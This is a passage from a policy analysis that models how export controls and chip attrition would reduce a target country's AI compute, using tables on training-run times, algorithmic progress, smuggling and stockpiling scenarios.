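These rates describe companies with plenty of chips and free access to ideas, and an isolated target would have neither. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of overall AI progress to algorithms, but stresses that finding better ones requires both researchers and computing power for experiments. A country with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, and each one uses chips that are then unavailable for other work.

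Some methods also help only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a technique makes a training run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient but one of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. Estimates based on ever-larger training runs may therefore overstate what a target gains if its runs stay the same size or shrink. GATE's designers acknowledge a similar weakness in their model, which treats algorithmic progress as a single number at every scale. The problem is more serious for someone with a small hidden cluster than for China, which could still do large training runs for decades.

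A ban on chip exports would not stop a target from downloading a model and benefiting from better methods without doing the training itself. Since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But companies already try to keep their methods secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had to omit most of its most informative evidence because Anthropic wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

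The table shows how much of the progress has to get through, using Barnett's lowest estimate and 5 percent attrition.

| Target's pace of algorithmic progress | Effective compute after five years (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| same as the world's, 3-fold a year | 188 |
| a quarter as fast, 3-fold every four years | 3.1 |
| a tenth as fast, 3-fold every ten years | 1.3 |
| none | 0.77 |

Even if algorithmic progress in the target country ran at a tenth of the world's pace, the target would gain more from better methods than it lost to broken chips. At 10 percent attrition, the gains and losses would roughly cancel out. A coalition that wants to reduce the target's absolute capabilities must therefore stop nearly all algorithmic progress there.

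A state seeking dominance gains from secrecy much sooner. If the target keeps up with new methods, its effective compute falls tenfold behind the leader's in 2.3 years, the same time as for its physical compute. If its methods improve at a tenth of the leader's pace, it falls that far behind in about 14 months.

### What a smaller stock can still train

Real training runs achieve perhaps 40 percent of an H100's rated speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The time for a run of C operations on N H100s, in seconds, is

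t = C / (N × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4)

A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about a month on 100,000 H100s and about two months on 50,000. The last column uses a tenth of China's stock, assuming the rest is busy or in the wrong place.

| Training run | 50,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 340,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 59 days | 29 days | 9 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10 months | 5 months | 6 weeks |
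| 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 years | 14 months | 4 months |

Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations, and many with considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports, based on a clarification on Twitter, that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows initial training.

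At the middle attrition rate, a tenth of China's stock would take 24 years to fall below 100,000 H100 equivalents. At the high rate, it would take nearly 12 years. Even then, China could repeat such a run every month, or complete one in six months with 16,000 H100s.

Huawei's data center at Horinger may already be large enough on its own. SpaceX's Colossus 2 is now the world's largest data center, and one that used to be the largest had the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. Horinger has 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. If Colossus 2 is at least as large as that earlier data center, Horinger has the equivalent of at least 49,000 H100s and could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months. This assumes that Huawei's chips can be used as efficiently as Nvidia's, which is generous because their software is less mature.

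The most capable models probably need more. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that Kaplan's wording is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models having taken more than 10²⁶. Nesov guesses that one of them, Claude Fable 5, took 3 × 10²⁶, and that newer methods could produce an equally capable model with a third of that. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Nesov guesses that the large model whose training Anthropic has postponed to January will take 1.5 × 10²⁷.

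China could match a run of that size in four months with a tenth of its stock, but it could not match the largest runs for much longer if they kept growing at their recent pace. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest runs reached 7.5 × 10²⁷ operations in early 2028, a tenth of China's stock would take 22 months to complete one. Within about one hardware generation, China would no longer be able to compete in training the largest models, but it could still train models like most of those Anthropic released in 2026.

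backslashN regards Kaplan's disclosure as very bad news for treaties that rely on tracking compute, because unmonitored chips could be enough to train a powerful model sooner than their designers assumed. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, which may still be a good deal more than 10²⁶. For a cut-off, the disclosure lowers the number of chips that the controller would have to wait to see fail. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations is lower still by a factor of 100.

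Running models takes even less computing power. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the AI chips made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's best models. If production keeps growing at recent rates, China's stock is perhaps 1 to 3 percent of that two-year total, so it might run between a hundred thousand and several million agents. Losing half its chips would halve that number, but a government could still use the remaining agents for surveillance, hacking or research.

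### Which assumptions matter most

Each row in the next table changes one assumption. The base case has 5 percent attrition, no inflow and a leader whose compute grows 2.6-fold a year.

| Change | Years until China has half its 2027 stock | Years until its compute falls tenfold relative to the leader's |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 13.5 | 2.3 |
| Attrition of 10 percent | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| China stockpiles half a year of extra chips first | 17.5 | 2.5 |
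| China stockpiles two years of extra chips first | 26 | 2.9 |
| Smuggling continues at a tenth of its 2025 rate | 23 | 2.3 |
| Chinese fabs keep making 500,000 a year | never | 2.6 |
| Chinese output halves every year | 19 | 2.5 |
| The leader's compute grows 1.5-fold a year | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| The leader's compute grows 4-fold a year | 13.5 | 1.6 |

The stockpiling rows assume that China stores finished chips as fast as it acquired them in 2026, about 1.56 million H100 equivalents a year. Huawei managed to store between half a year's and two years' supply of various parts. Two years of extra purchases would delay the halving by nearly 13 years because chips fail slowly, but would delay the relative decline by less than eight months because the leader grows so quickly.

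The smuggling row probably understates the problem because it assumes a constant 48,000 H100 equivalents a year, although newer chips are more powerful. If smugglers brought in the same number of chips every year and performance per chip kept growing 1.6-fold a year, the inflow would exceed failures by the fourth year. China's stock would fall at most about 7 percent below its starting level at 5 percent attrition, and 22 percent below it at 10 percent attrition.

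The controller could avoid this by halting progress in its own chips, but the relative decline would then be slower. A coalition has to choose which kind of reversal it wants before it decides what to do about chip research.

### If AI speeds up chipmaking

The dates for Chinese lithography come mostly from ASML's history, when people did all the engineering. AI could shorten the work, but some of it consists of building machines, polishing mirrors and waiting for test wafers. Suppose China needs six more years to make 7-nanometer chips on its own machines, and AI can speed up half of that work fivefold. The total falls to

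3 + 3/5 = 3.6 years

and even infinitely fast AI could not reduce it below three. The even split is a guess. Engineers also cannot test many complete designs in a year, however quickly AI produces them, because making each one takes about eight months.

With the speed-up, Chinese machines would be ready in the second half of 2030 instead of early 2033. If Chinese production stopped completely until the machines were ready, China would lose 17 percent of its chips rather than 26 percent. At the current rate, the leader's compute would grow about 30-fold in 3.6 years, so Chinese fabs would resume production very far behind.

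The target might have weaker AI for this work than its rivals, but it would not have to train its own. A downloadable model a few months behind the frontier could still help with optics or process control, and a small part of the target's existing chips would be enough to run it. Such a model is also harder for the controller to deny than new chips.

AI could speed up the leader as well. New fabs and data centers take years to build, so faster engineering would probably improve the leader's algorithms first. If the leader's algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold while the target's stood still, its lead in effective compute would grow tenfold roughly every eight months. It is hard to judge from outside whether AI has already begun to accelerate research that much. Even METR, which had extensive access to Anthropic, reported significant uncertainty about what the evidence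 meant.

Faster AI progress would make waiting for chips to fail less useful to everyone. If the decisive advances came by January 2030 and chips failed at the middle attrition rate, China would still have 86 percent of its 2027 chips, even if it received no replacements.
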